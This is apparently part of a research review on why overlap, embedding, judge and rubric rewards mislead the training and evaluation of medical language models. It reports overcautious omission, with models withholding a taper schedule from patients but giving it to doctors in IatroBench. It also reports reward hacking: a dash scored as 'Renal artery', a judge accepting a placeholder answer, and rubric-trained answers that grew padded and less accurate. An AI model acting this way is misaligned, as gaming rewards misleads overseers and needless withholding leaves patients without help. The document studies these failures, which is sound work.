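BERTScore ranked Mistral above Claude, the most accurate model in the test, and Llama above Meditron, which gave more than three times as many correct answers as Llama. The judge ranked all four models correctly but was much stricter than the students, so their near-perfect correlation doesn't mean they agreed on how many answers were right. The students also found that about 6% of the questions had a wrong reference answer, an error that no comparison with the reference can detect.

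The team cites MedHELM, a 2026 evaluation by Bedi and colleagues, as earlier evidence that BERTScore may not reliably distinguish better medical models from worse ones.

Part of the difficulty is that BERTScore values fall in a narrow range. *MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about medical images. RadFM, a radiology model, scored 86.1 on BERTScore, and three general-purpose models scored 87.4 to 87.8. A judge model given the reference answers rated RadFM 1.89 out of 5 and the other three between 3.70 and 4.04. In this test, a difference of less than two points in BERTScore separated mostly poor answers from mostly good ones.

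Exact match did not reflect the judge's ratings any better. Ming-UniVision matched the reference more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (25.7% of questions versus 18.1%), but the judge rated it lower (2.82 versus 4.00). Yang and colleagues use exact match only to record closed-form answers and state that it "is not a measure of clinical quality" for free text or reports.

### How averages hide errors

These findings look inconsistent largely because the studies addressed different questions. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked systems by their average over 100 answers, and so did the Arabic study. A score can rank systems well this way even if it is often wrong about single answers.

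Suppose system A's answers are always 0.10 better than system B's, and an overlap score measures each answer's quality with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.20. On a single question, A's answer will score higher about 64% of the time. Averaging over 100 questions shrinks the error to a tenth of its size, so A's average will be higher more than 99.9% of the time.

The medical students' disagreements about single answers also hardly affected the order of the 28 systems. When two students judged whether an answer addressed the question, they chose the same label only 58% of the time. But a ranking based on one student's rating per answer had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking based on all three ratings. This figure is somewhat inflated because the single ratings are also part of the full set.

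Soni and Demner-Fushman also report that the automatic scores agreed with people better on whole systems than on individual answers, as earlier research had found. Böhm and colleagues saw the same gap with news summaries. Judge models are also affected: when three clinicians rated 1,000 individual cases for Yang and colleagues, the rank correlation between their ratings and the judge's scores was 0.61, compared with 0.98 for whole models in the Arabic study. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so averaging across answers may explain only part of that difference.

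GRPO averages over thousands of questions during training, so random errors in the reward mostly cancel out and slow training more than they misdirect it. Systematic errors add up instead. Overlap scores have systematic errors, such as penalizing every word that isn't in the reference.

An invented example shows how such an error can stay hidden. Three systems each write two answers to the same question, one with a necessary warning and one without. Clinicians rate the answers from 1 to 6 and, in each pair, prefer the one with the warning. The reference doesn't mention the warning, so including it lowers the overlap score by 0.05.

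| System | Rating without warning | Rating with warning | Overlap without warning | Overlap with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Strong | 5 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The overlap score ranks the three systems in the same order as the clinicians do. Across all six answers, its rank correlation with the clinicians' ratings is 0.83. But within each system, the score is higher for the worse answer. GRPO samples from a single policy, so it would compare only the answers in one row of the table. If those two answers formed the group, the one without the warning would get an advantage of +1 and the one with it −1.

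The dental correlations could have a similar problem. If Wu and colleagues pooled reports from novices, seniors and the model, as seems likely, part of the correlation comes from the large differences between those writers. To test a reward directly, clinicians would rate several answers that one model wrote to the same question, and researchers would check whether the score ranks them in the same order. None of these studies reports how well the two rankings agree.

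### Four answers about antibiotics

A case that Soni and Demner-Fushman print in full illustrates what a GRPO group might look like. An 88-year-old woman was given antibiotics in hospital after hitting her head, and her child asked whether she had needed them. According to her record, a chest X-ray had shown that she was developing pneumonia. In a 64-word answer, the clinician explains this and concludes that the antibiotics were necessary.

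The table gives the token F1 of four answers against the clinician's answer. The first three come from the systems in the study, and the fourth is invented.

| Answer | Token F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the X-ray, the pneumonia and the recovery | 0.50 | +1.68 |
| Calls the antibiotics a precaution after the head injury, which contradicts the record | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Finds no information on whether they were necessary | 0.24 | −0.50 |
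| "She was given IV antibiotics because of pneumonia" | 0.19 | −0.92 |

The best answer gets the highest score by a wide margin, which fits the score's good record at ranking systems. The students also rated that answer best on all three criteria. But the short, correct answer scores lowest, below a false answer and a response that doesn't answer the question, so the update would discourage it most strongly.

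The non-answer gets much of its score from restating the question. It shares eight consecutive words with the clinician's answer, "was given antibiotics during her hospital stay because", but gives no reason. This reference penalises brevity, unlike the short ones in the Jaccard experiments, so a model trained on references like it could learn to fill its answers with words from the question.

If every answer in the group had been 60 to 75 words long, as the study's limit encouraged, there would have been no short answer to show the problem. In a training run, the policy has no length limit unless the team sets one.

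### Agreement measured before training

Most of the texts in these studies did not come from models trained to maximise the score. Such training can produce high-scoring answers that other systems rarely write. In the antibiotics case, one might be "The patient was given antibiotics during her hospital stay. Therefore, the antibiotics were necessary during her hospital stay." It gives no reason for the treatment and never mentions pneumonia, but its token F1 is 0.44, close to the best answer's. Of the 28 systems, 24 were entries in a competition that partly scored similarity to the clinicians' answers, so their builders had a reason to raise overlap. But designing a system with a score in mind searches for high scores less effectively than reinforcement learning does, so we can infer little from the rankings about a model trained directly on the score.

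Agreement failed in this way for Paulus and colleagues' news summariser, whose highest ROUGE scores came with its least readable summaries. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* adds some medical evidence, although the team didn't train on an overlap score. They fine-tuned different layers of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B on multiple-choice questions, then had each version write the doctor's final reply in 100 patient conversations. GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply reached the conclusion physicians had set for the case.

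| Layers trained (of 40) | BERTScore | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 44% |
| 1–24 | 57.2 | 72% |
| All | 56.0 | 68% |
| 1–34 | 52.5 | 64% |
| 24–40 | 48.3 | 76% |
| 34–40 | 48.3 | 75% |

The untrained model had the highest BERTScore but by far the fewest correct replies, and the two versions with the lowest BERTScore had the most correct replies. With only 100 conversations, differences of a few points between the trained versions could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the untrained model is too large for that. The trained models wrote short replies that often mixed Arabic with another language. This probably lowered their similarity to the physicians' Arabic replies, but the judge had instructions not to penalise it.

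The judge counted a reply as correct if its clinical direction was right, even if it left out details, so the extra correct replies may still have been incomplete. The team had also validated the judge on short exam answers, not on conversations. Even so, a developer who relied on BERTScore here would have kept the least accurate version of one model, although BERTScore had ranked 18 different models fairly well on the exam questions.

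BERTScore also overrated poor answers in another run, in which the team fine-tuned all the layers without the part of the training objective that aligned Arabic with English. The model's multiple-choice accuracy fell almost to chance, yet its written answers had unusually high BERTScores. The judge's results showed that these answers were degenerate, repetitive text.

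## Whether short answers are unsafe answers

A three-word diagnosis can be correct and still leave a patient without the advice they needed. In recent benchmarks, most severe errors in language models' medical advice are omissions. There is much less evidence in them that short answers cause these omissions. Models also omit the crucial step from long answers, sometimes out of caution, and a six-word answer can include it.

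### Severe errors in advice to doctors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. NOHARM has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with changed details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history.

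For each case, the team listed about 42 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or telling the patient when to come back. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each of the 4,249 actions on a scale from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean the same for taking the action, and ratings of 4 to 6 are equivocal. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated its potential harm as severe.

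The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, and that share tended to be higher for weaker models.

Wu and colleagues also calculated the harm if the doctor did nothing, which is equivalent to an empty answer. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the shortest possible answer is severely unsafe only for some questions. In the other 63%, no omission counts as severe, because doing nothing already leaves out every appropriate action.

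Omissions may also look more common than they are. The automatic grader matched each answer against the list of options and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not expect a specialist's reply to cover. The team says its harm rates describe these cases and do not measure injury to real patients.

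Some of the most dangerous answers are dangerous for reasons other than missing content. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion after preventive drugs. Both plans have five points in the shortened form that the paper prints, so their length doesn't show which is safer.

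### Omissions that come from caution

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites an earlier version of NOHARM in which omissions made up 76.6% of all errors, and examines one possible cause. Safety training may teach models to avoid saying anything dangerous without teaching them that withholding information can also be dangerous. The benchmark has 60 invented scenarios, including six controls where caution is right. In the rest, the cautious standard advice doesn't solve the user's problem. Omission harm is scored from 0 to 4 and commission harm from 0 to 3.

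| Model | Mean omission harm (0–4) | Mean commission harm (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission harm, partly because 18 of its 125 scored responses were empty. An empty response contains no errors, but it gets the maximum omission score of 4. Without these responses, the model's mean omission harm is 0.64, the lowest in the table.

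The scores come from Claude Opus 4.6, which followed a checklist written by Gringras, a physician. Opus also graded its own answers. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was far more lenient and found no omission harm in 86.6% of the responses that Opus scored 1 or higher. Two physicians, including Gringras, graded 100 responses by Gemini's rules and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Only seven responses were scored by both Opus and the physicians. Opus gave them an average of 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00.

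The table may therefore exaggerate omission harm, but the graders also used different definitions. Under Gemini's rules, an answer that offers at least one workable next step can't score above 1. A model can refuse a patient's request, send them to an emergency department and score 0.

Model judges can also disagree when they look for omissions without a checklist. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to look for harmful omissions in answers to patients' questions about mental health. The number of omissions found varied by model. The models also disagreed about whether an answer told the patient to seek care, manage at home or get tests, with an average kappa of 0.118, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. NOHARM's grader, which had a fixed list of actions and used stronger models, reached a kappa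 of 0.80 with physicians.

To distinguish caution from ignorance, Gringras wrote 22 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, a patient asks about a case in one version and a doctor asks about much the same case in the other. In one pair, the patient has taken 6 mg of alprazolam a day for three years. They have ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks, so they ask for a schedule to taper off the drug. Opus refused to give one in all five of its graded answers, but each answer warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous, listed signs of an emergency and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked instead, all five answers included a schedule.

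The patient's answers left out one specific thing, though they were not terse. The omission may have been partly justified, because even according to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short for a full taper.

Averaged over five models (all but GPT-5.2), omission harm was higher for patients than for doctors, by 0.38 points in Opus's ratings and 0.22 in Gemini's. A closer check of eight pairs suggests that caution was the cause. The models covered 68.9% of the actions most likely to conflict with safety training when a patient asked, and 82.0% when a doctor did. They covered other necessary actions at nearly the same rate, 71.2% for patients and 72.9% for doctors. If the models had just been giving patients shorter answers, they would probably have covered less of both kinds of action.

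An overlap reward could produce a similar omission for a different reason, by teaching the model to stop after the diagnosis. Such a model would leave out the next step regardless of who is asking or whether the topic is sensitive. IatroBench shows that missing content can matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of brevity.

### How HealthBench scores an omission

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 health conversations with patients and professionals. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A judge model decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is

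sum of points for all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points available.

A reply that omits something misses the points for that content and may also lose points under a negative criterion such as "fails to direct the user to call emergency". *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint despite treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The table compares the detailed reply from the company's own system with an invented six-word reply, "Call the rapid response team now."

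| Criterion | Points | Detailed reply | Six-word reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | +10 |

The detailed reply covers more of the treatment but scores below zero because it omits the instruction for the clinician to get help. The six-word reply scores 0.40. It is far from complete but includes the step the physicians considered most important.

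Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives some indication of how much each category counts on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Gemma 4, the base for NAVER's medical model, scored 73 for communication, 55 for instruction following, 35 for accuracy, 21 for completeness and 9 for context awareness. These scores average 39, but the overall score was 23, so communication and instruction following must carry little weight, and most of the points depend on the other three categories.

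Both completeness and context awareness cover omissions. For example, an answer loses context awareness points if it fails to ask a patient for a missing detail. NAVER's training raised Gemma's overall score to 42, with the largest gains in context awareness (to 36) and completeness (to 46).

HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, appeared in 2026 with 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. In about a third of them, the physicians were trying to make the assistant fail. NAVER ran both tests the same year with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The table shows some of the results for models that reason before answering.

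| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 51.48 | 59.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.26 | 69.20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.14 | 66.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 23.14 | 49.32 |

A model can do well on medical exam questions and still leave out much of what physicians want in a reply. Gemini had the highest score in NAVER's comparison on a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, but it came last in this table on both conversation tests.

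### What happens when answers get longer

Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, so the scores above may partly reward length. HealthBench Professional therefore defines an adjusted score that penalises long replies. One trial model that NAVER trained on a rubric reward scored 56.19 on HealthBench Hard before this adjustment and 3.82 after it. The size of the penalty depends on a judgement about how much extra text burdens the reader, and neither score measures whether the longer replies were safer.

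In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied answer length by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical problems in Chinese. The median length rose from about 510 characters for concise answers to 1,900 for detailed ones with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from about 820 to 2,520 with Qwen3.8-Max. On average, each additional 1,000 characters was associated with a score 0.058 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

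An answer with any of the listed safety-critical errors, such as altering a test result, got no points, so longer answers didn't score higher simply for saying more. They had more chances to make such an error, but on average they gained more points from the extra content than they lost to these errors. The instruction to be detailed probably changed what the models included, so length alone may not explain the gain. The benchmark also rewards some content that readers may not miss, such as the name of a supporting source when the question asked only for an interpretation of the case.

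*MDIA* (2026), a medical system in which several models work together, scored lowest on HealthBench Professional when its answers were shortest. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. Beyond 5,000 characters, the length penalty took away more points than the extra content added. The short answers may have been replies to different kinds of questions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

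The team then told the system to cut filler but keep doses, time limits, warning signs and alternative diagnoses. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score improved. A model can evidently write much less without losing the important content if it is told what to keep. An overlap reward with a short reference favors shorter answers without exempting that content from cuts.

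*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers to a given question usually scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But a model that wrote answers of about 230 characters had almost the same average score as one that wrote about 520 (0.875 and 0.868). According to the paper, judges with a rubric reward the criteria an answer covers, so length matters only when it brings in more of them.

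NOHARM's results are compatible with this. NOHARM tested prompts that asked for complete recommendations in about 200 or 500 words. These prompts improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical search tools worse, possibly because the tools' developers had already tuned them to give suitable medical advice. NOHARM also penalised answers longer than the longest expert reference, and the ranking of models barely changed. That check used the 200-word prompt, so there may have been little excess text to penalise.

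Extra text can also delay the urgent point. Gringras counted the tokens in each answer before its first usable instruction. The median was 31 for Opus, which had the least omission harm, and 101 for Llama 4, which had the most. Across all answers, however, this count correlated only weakly with omission harm (0.21).

None of these experiments tested answers as short as those from the Jaccard runs. Even the concise answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had hundreds of characters, whereas Qiu and colleagues' model averaged fewer than seven tokens. A 200-word answer has room for several actions and a warning, but seven tokens can hold at most one of these, so the choice of which one to include matters far more.

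### One question, four answers

In an invented example, a patient writes: "I've taken ibuprofen every day for a month for my back. Since yesterday my stools have been black and I feel dizzy. What's causing it?" The dataset's reference answer is "Bleeding stomach ulcer", and the table compares four possible replies:

- **Terse:** "Bleeding stomach ulcer."
- **Urgent:** "Go to an emergency department now."
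- **Complete:** "This may be a bleeding stomach ulcer from the ibuprofen. Stop taking it and go to an emergency department now. Do not drive yourself. Call an ambulance if you faint or vomit blood."
- **Padded:** Several paragraphs on harmless causes of black stools, how ibuprofen affects the stomach and which foods to avoid, followed by the complete reply at the end.

| Reply | What it gives the patient | What it lacks | Jaccard score |
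|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | The likely cause | Any sign of urgency, and the advice to stop ibuprofen | 1 |
| Urgent | The most important step | The cause, and the advice to stop ibuprofen | 0 |
| Complete | The cause, what to stop, where to go and when to call an ambulance | Nothing urgent | 0.09 |
| Padded | The same advice, plus background | Nothing, but the urgent advice comes last | about 0.02 |

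(The padded score assumes about 150 distinct words.)

The terse reply is correct, but a patient who doesn't know that a bleeding ulcer is an emergency might wait for a routine appointment or take another ibuprofen. The urgent reply is only three words longer and much safer. The padded reply contains everything in the complete one, but a dizzy patient may stop reading at the paragraph about harmless causes.

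If the four replies formed a GRPO group, only the terse one would get a positive advantage (+1.73), and the urgent one would get the lowest (−0.67). The reward is harmful here mainly because it favours the wrong short reply. If the reference were "Go to an emergency department now", the same formula would favour the urgent reply.

Whether a short answer is safe also depends on the reader. "Bleeding stomach ulcer" would be enough for an examiner, and perhaps for a doctor who is already treating the patient and wants a quick second opinion. Most datasets with short references come from exams, so they suit readers who don't need to be told what to do next.

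### What readers do with a full answer

An answer can include the right advice without the reader acting on it. The NOHARM team tested this with 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI tools for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two and any resource they liked for two.

The physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had recommended. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's. The physicians also thought of useful steps that GPT-5.4 had missed, so an incomplete answer doesn't necessarily lead to an incomplete plan.

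Patients may find it harder to fill such gaps or use the information a model can provide. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public who used language models for medical advice did no better than a control group. On their own, the same models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases.

Neither study varied answer length, so neither shows whether shorter replies would have led to better or worse decisions. Physicians might have overlooked less of the advice in a shorter reply, or they might have had fewer good suggestions to use.

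The benchmarks also don't show how overlap rewards affect safety, because NOHARM, IatroBench and Zhao and colleagues' tests didn't compare models trained with and without them. Qiu and colleagues came closer by testing their Jaccard-trained models on 100 HealthBench dialogues, but the results were mixed and didn't count omissions separately. KMed-31B also provides only partial evidence. NAVER's team trained the specialist models for exam questions with exact match and the conversation model with rubrics, then combined them into a single model, so the rise in HealthBench scores doesn't show what exact match would have done alone.

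## Rewards that replace word matching, and how they fail

Instead of matching words, developers can compare the answer and the reference as vectors or as sets of medical codes, or ask another model whether the two agree. They can also replace the single reference with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. These rewards can match "Administer intravenous normal saline" to "IV NS", but models have learned to exploit several of them. Like overlap rewards, vectors, codes and most judge models give no credit for a necessary warning that the reference leaves out. A rubric can give that credit, but training on rubrics tends to produce very long answers.

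### A dash that matched "Renal artery"

Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, compared several of these rewards on one model. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, on 51,335 questions about medical images. Their full reward adds up four checks, each worth 1 or 0 before weighting:

- A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads the answer beside the reference and outputs YES or NO.
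- An embedding model for medical text turns the answer and the reference into vectors. The answer passes if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8.
- The response has to name the right type of image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan.
- The response has to use the required tags.

The weights are about 0.51 for the judge, 0.34 for the embedding, 0.05 for the image type and 0.10 for the format. The table shows average scores on 17 medical tests, 11 with text only and 6 with images. A larger model from the same family as the judge graded them.

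| Reward (all include the format check) | Text tests | Image tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
| String matching | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Embedding | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and embedding | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
| All four checks | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

Training with string matching or embedding similarity alone lowered the model's average score, and training with the judge alone raised it by only 0.002. Across different splits of the weight between the judge and embedding similarity, the average ranged from 0.579 to 0.589. That range is as wide as the gap between string matching and the judge, so the experiment is better evidence for combining rewards than for preferring either the judge or embedding similarity alone to string matching.

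These scores also make the single rewards look better than they are, because Mullappilly and colleagues took them from checkpoints saved before reward hacking set in. With the embedding reward, one answer to a question about an arrow in an image was just "-", and it received the full 1.0 even though the reference was "Renal artery". The reward gives full credit for any similarity of 0.8 or more, so the two vectors need not have been identical. The judge accepted an answer stating that the largest organ in the picture was "[insert your answer here based on the medical reasoning provided above]". It had access to the reference, "Lung", and apparently treated the placeholder as if it contained that word.

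Combining the checks reduces the reward for a dash but doesn't remove the incentive to produce one. With the right tags and image type, a dash that the embedding model wrongly scores as a match gets a reward of about 0.49, while an ordinary wrong answer gets about 0.15. In a group of one such dash and four ordinary wrong answers, the dash would get an advantage of +2.0. The team sets the embedding reward to zero for answers that are very short or mostly punctuation. This rule blocks the dash, but it could also withhold credit from a correct one-word answer. It doesn't catch an answer that omits a warning, because a complete diagnosis can easily be long enough to pass.

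Medical experts preferred MediX-R1 to three other medical or general models in 72.7% of cases. None of those models was the same model trained with a different reward, so the result is weak evidence about the reward itself. The paper also does not report answer lengths.

### Similarity scores bunched near the top

In *Breaking Reward Collapse*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that embedding rewards also barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. During training, their model's answers had an average BERTScore of 0.986 and an average cosine similarity of 0.903, with little spread around either average. (The paper gives the variance of BERTScore as 0.029, which is impossible for a score that averages 0.986 and can't exceed 1. The figure is probably a standard deviation.)

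GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so even tiny differences between them can produce advantages as large as big differences would. The paper's claim that such similar scores leave advantages near zero is therefore not quite right. The narrow range does matter when the similarity score is added to a more variable one, as in this paper's reward, which gives 40% of the weight to similarity, 40% to single-word BLEU and ROUGE, and 20% to format.

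Suppose the reference is "myocardial infarction" and the model gives two answers, "heart attack" and "cerebral infarction", which is a stroke. The first shares no words with the reference and the second shares one of two, so their overlap scores are 0 and 0.5. If their similarity scores were 0.95 and 0.92, and overlap and similarity each had a weight of 0.4, the content part of the reward would be 0.38 for the heart attack and 0.57 for the stroke. The similarity score ranks the answers correctly, but its range is so narrow that word overlap determines which answer gets the higher reward.

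The team's system, ARMed, widens the range of similarity scores. It keeps a history of recent scores, sets a threshold at a chosen percentile and stretches the differences around it with an S-shaped curve. If this turned 0.95 and 0.92 into 0.9 and 0.2, the totals would be 0.36 and 0.28, and the heart attack answer would have the higher total. But stretching preserves the order of the similarity scores. If the embedding model had scored the stroke answer higher, stretching would have made the error larger.

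| Training of the 3B model | Three familiar datasets | VQA-Med | PMC-VQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.07 | 57.35 | 46.80 | 18.35 |
| GRPO, original similarity scores | 77.73 | 48.75 | 48.10 | 20.65 |
| GRPO, stretched similarity scores | 78.83 | 56.08 | 47.30 | 20.90 |

The stretched scores look better in the first two columns, but those columns use a measure that is half BLEU and ROUGE and half BERTScore and cosine similarity, the same four scores used in the reward. The last two columns show accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which doesn't depend on wording. There the stretched version lost 0.8 points on one test and gained 0.25 on the other, so there is no clear sign that stretching made the model better at medicine.

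Liu and colleagues also noticed that the model reused answers that had earned high rewards before, even when a similar-looking question needed a different one. To correct this, they added supervised training on a more varied set of answers, including rare ones. The final model averaged 82.15 on the familiar datasets, but that score can't be attributed to the reward alone because of the added training.

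### Medical codes in place of words

Tanna and Jindal compare answers by the UMLS codes of the medical concepts in them. They wanted a reward that detects when a model names the wrong drug from a plausible list, such as penicillin G instead of ceftriaxone for meningitis. A judge might miss this error if both answers read well.

Training the 3.8B model with the judge but without the code-based concept reward raised what the paper calls exact match from 56.0% to 66.7%. The score was 59.2% with the concept reward but no judge, and 70.0% with both. On the 500-question test, the 3.3-point gain from adding the concept reward to the judge could be due to chance (p = 0.18), as could the combined reward's 2-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning (p = 0.41, 95% confidence interval −3 to +7 points).

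"Exact match" can't have its usual meaning here. An answer identical to its reference has a token F1 of 1, so if 70% of answers were identical, the average token F1 would be at least 0.70, but the paper reports 0.202. Perhaps an answer counts as correct when it contains the reference.

The paper's main result is a rise in token F1 from 0.145 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.202 with the combined reward. Tanna and Jindal interpret the rise as more correct clinical content, but shorter answers could also explain it. If a typical answer contained the whole reference both times, making it about 30% shorter could produce the same rise without any added clinical content. They don't report answer lengths, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

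The reward also depends on the software that finds the codes. On a labelled clinical sample, 78% of the codes it assigned were right, and it found 67% of the codes it should have. If it misses the only concept in a reference answer, no reply can earn credit for that question. The score also ignores the order of concepts and the relations between them, so a reply that names the right drugs in a nonsensical order can still score well.

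Every reinforcement learning run on a 7B model collapsed between steps 250 and 500, whatever the learning rate or the strength of the drift penalty. Tanna and Jindal blame the way they built that penalty into the training objective, although the smaller models did not collapse under the same settings. They didn't try a different reward at this size, so the collapse is weak evidence against using medical codes as a reward. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 7B model reached 77.5%, higher than any of their reinforcement learning results.

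### A verifier trained for medicine

The medical verifier from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project, published in December 2024, is an early example of a judge trained to check medical answers. Chen and colleagues first used verification to find chains of thought that reached the right answer, which they used as training examples. They then used the verifier's verdicts as the reward for reinforcement learning.

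The model did well on the questions it was built for, but newer systems have mostly overtaken it. *G3PO* (2026) found it competitive on only one of four medical benchmarks. Its scores on conversations are more revealing, because agreement with a short reference teaches a model little about what else a patient needs. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 8B version on 500 HealthBench conversations and gave it 17.05 out of 100 for completeness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model it started from, scored 15.99, so the medical training had hardly changed how much of the necessary content its replies included.

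*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to search external medical sources before deciding whether a chain of thought contains an error. This could catch false statements that a simple comparison with the reference answer would miss. But the verifier may still pass an answer that gives the correct diagnosis and omits a warning, because the reasoning contains no error.

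### Why rubrics favour long answers

A rubric reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If every criterion only checks whether some piece of content is present, adding text can't lower the score. Suppose a rubric has K equally weighted criteria, and an extra sentence has a probability p of meeting one more of them. Adding the sentence raises the expected reward by p/K, which is positive whenever p is above zero. With token F1, an extra word raises the expected score only if its probability of matching is more than half the current score.

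The four replies to the patient with a bleeding ulcer show the reversal: the bare diagnosis, the bare instruction to go to an emergency department, the complete reply and its padded version. A rubric might require a reply to name the likely cause, advise stopping ibuprofen, send the patient to an emergency department and list the signs that call for an ambulance. The table shows how the replies score on these four criteria, and then with a fifth criterion, an explanation of how ibuprofen damages the stomach.

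| Reply | Criteria met, of four | Advantage | Criteria met, of five | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | −1.00 | 1 | −0.98 |
| Urgent | 1 | −1.00 | 1 | −0.98 |
| Complete | 4 | +1.00 | 4 | +0.70 |
| Padded | 4 | +1.00 | 5 | +1.26 |

The four criteria improve on Jaccard by giving a negative advantage to the terse reply, which was the only reply with a positive advantage under Jaccard. But they score the complete reply and the padded one equally, even though the padded one puts the urgent advice last, and adding one harmless criterion makes the padded reply score highest. Weighting the criteria equally also makes the instruction to seek emergency care count no more than the diagnosis.

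Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from an existing collection. In a sample of those rubrics, criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria requiring accuracy or forbidding something carried 8.6%. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

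The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training with a strong verifier. The share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three frontier models then compared answers from before and after training. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%, and gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

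| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The safety rating covered missing warnings as well as dangerous advice. It fell slightly even though the answers had become more complete, so the added content doesn't seem to have made them safer.

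The instructions to the judges may have exaggerated the preference for the original model. Judges had to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. They also had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities before giving an overall score. No clinician compared the answers, and each version of the model was trained only once. Still, the fall in factual correctness fits the team's separate finding that incorrect claims increased as the answers got longer.

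The original model could already produce much of what the rubrics required. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into its prompt, its answers scored 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.25 when it saw only the question. Training with a weak verifier never raised its question-only score above 0.38. A model that can't see the rubric has to guess which facts will earn credit, and an easy way to do that is to list more of them.

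### Credit for content that isn't there

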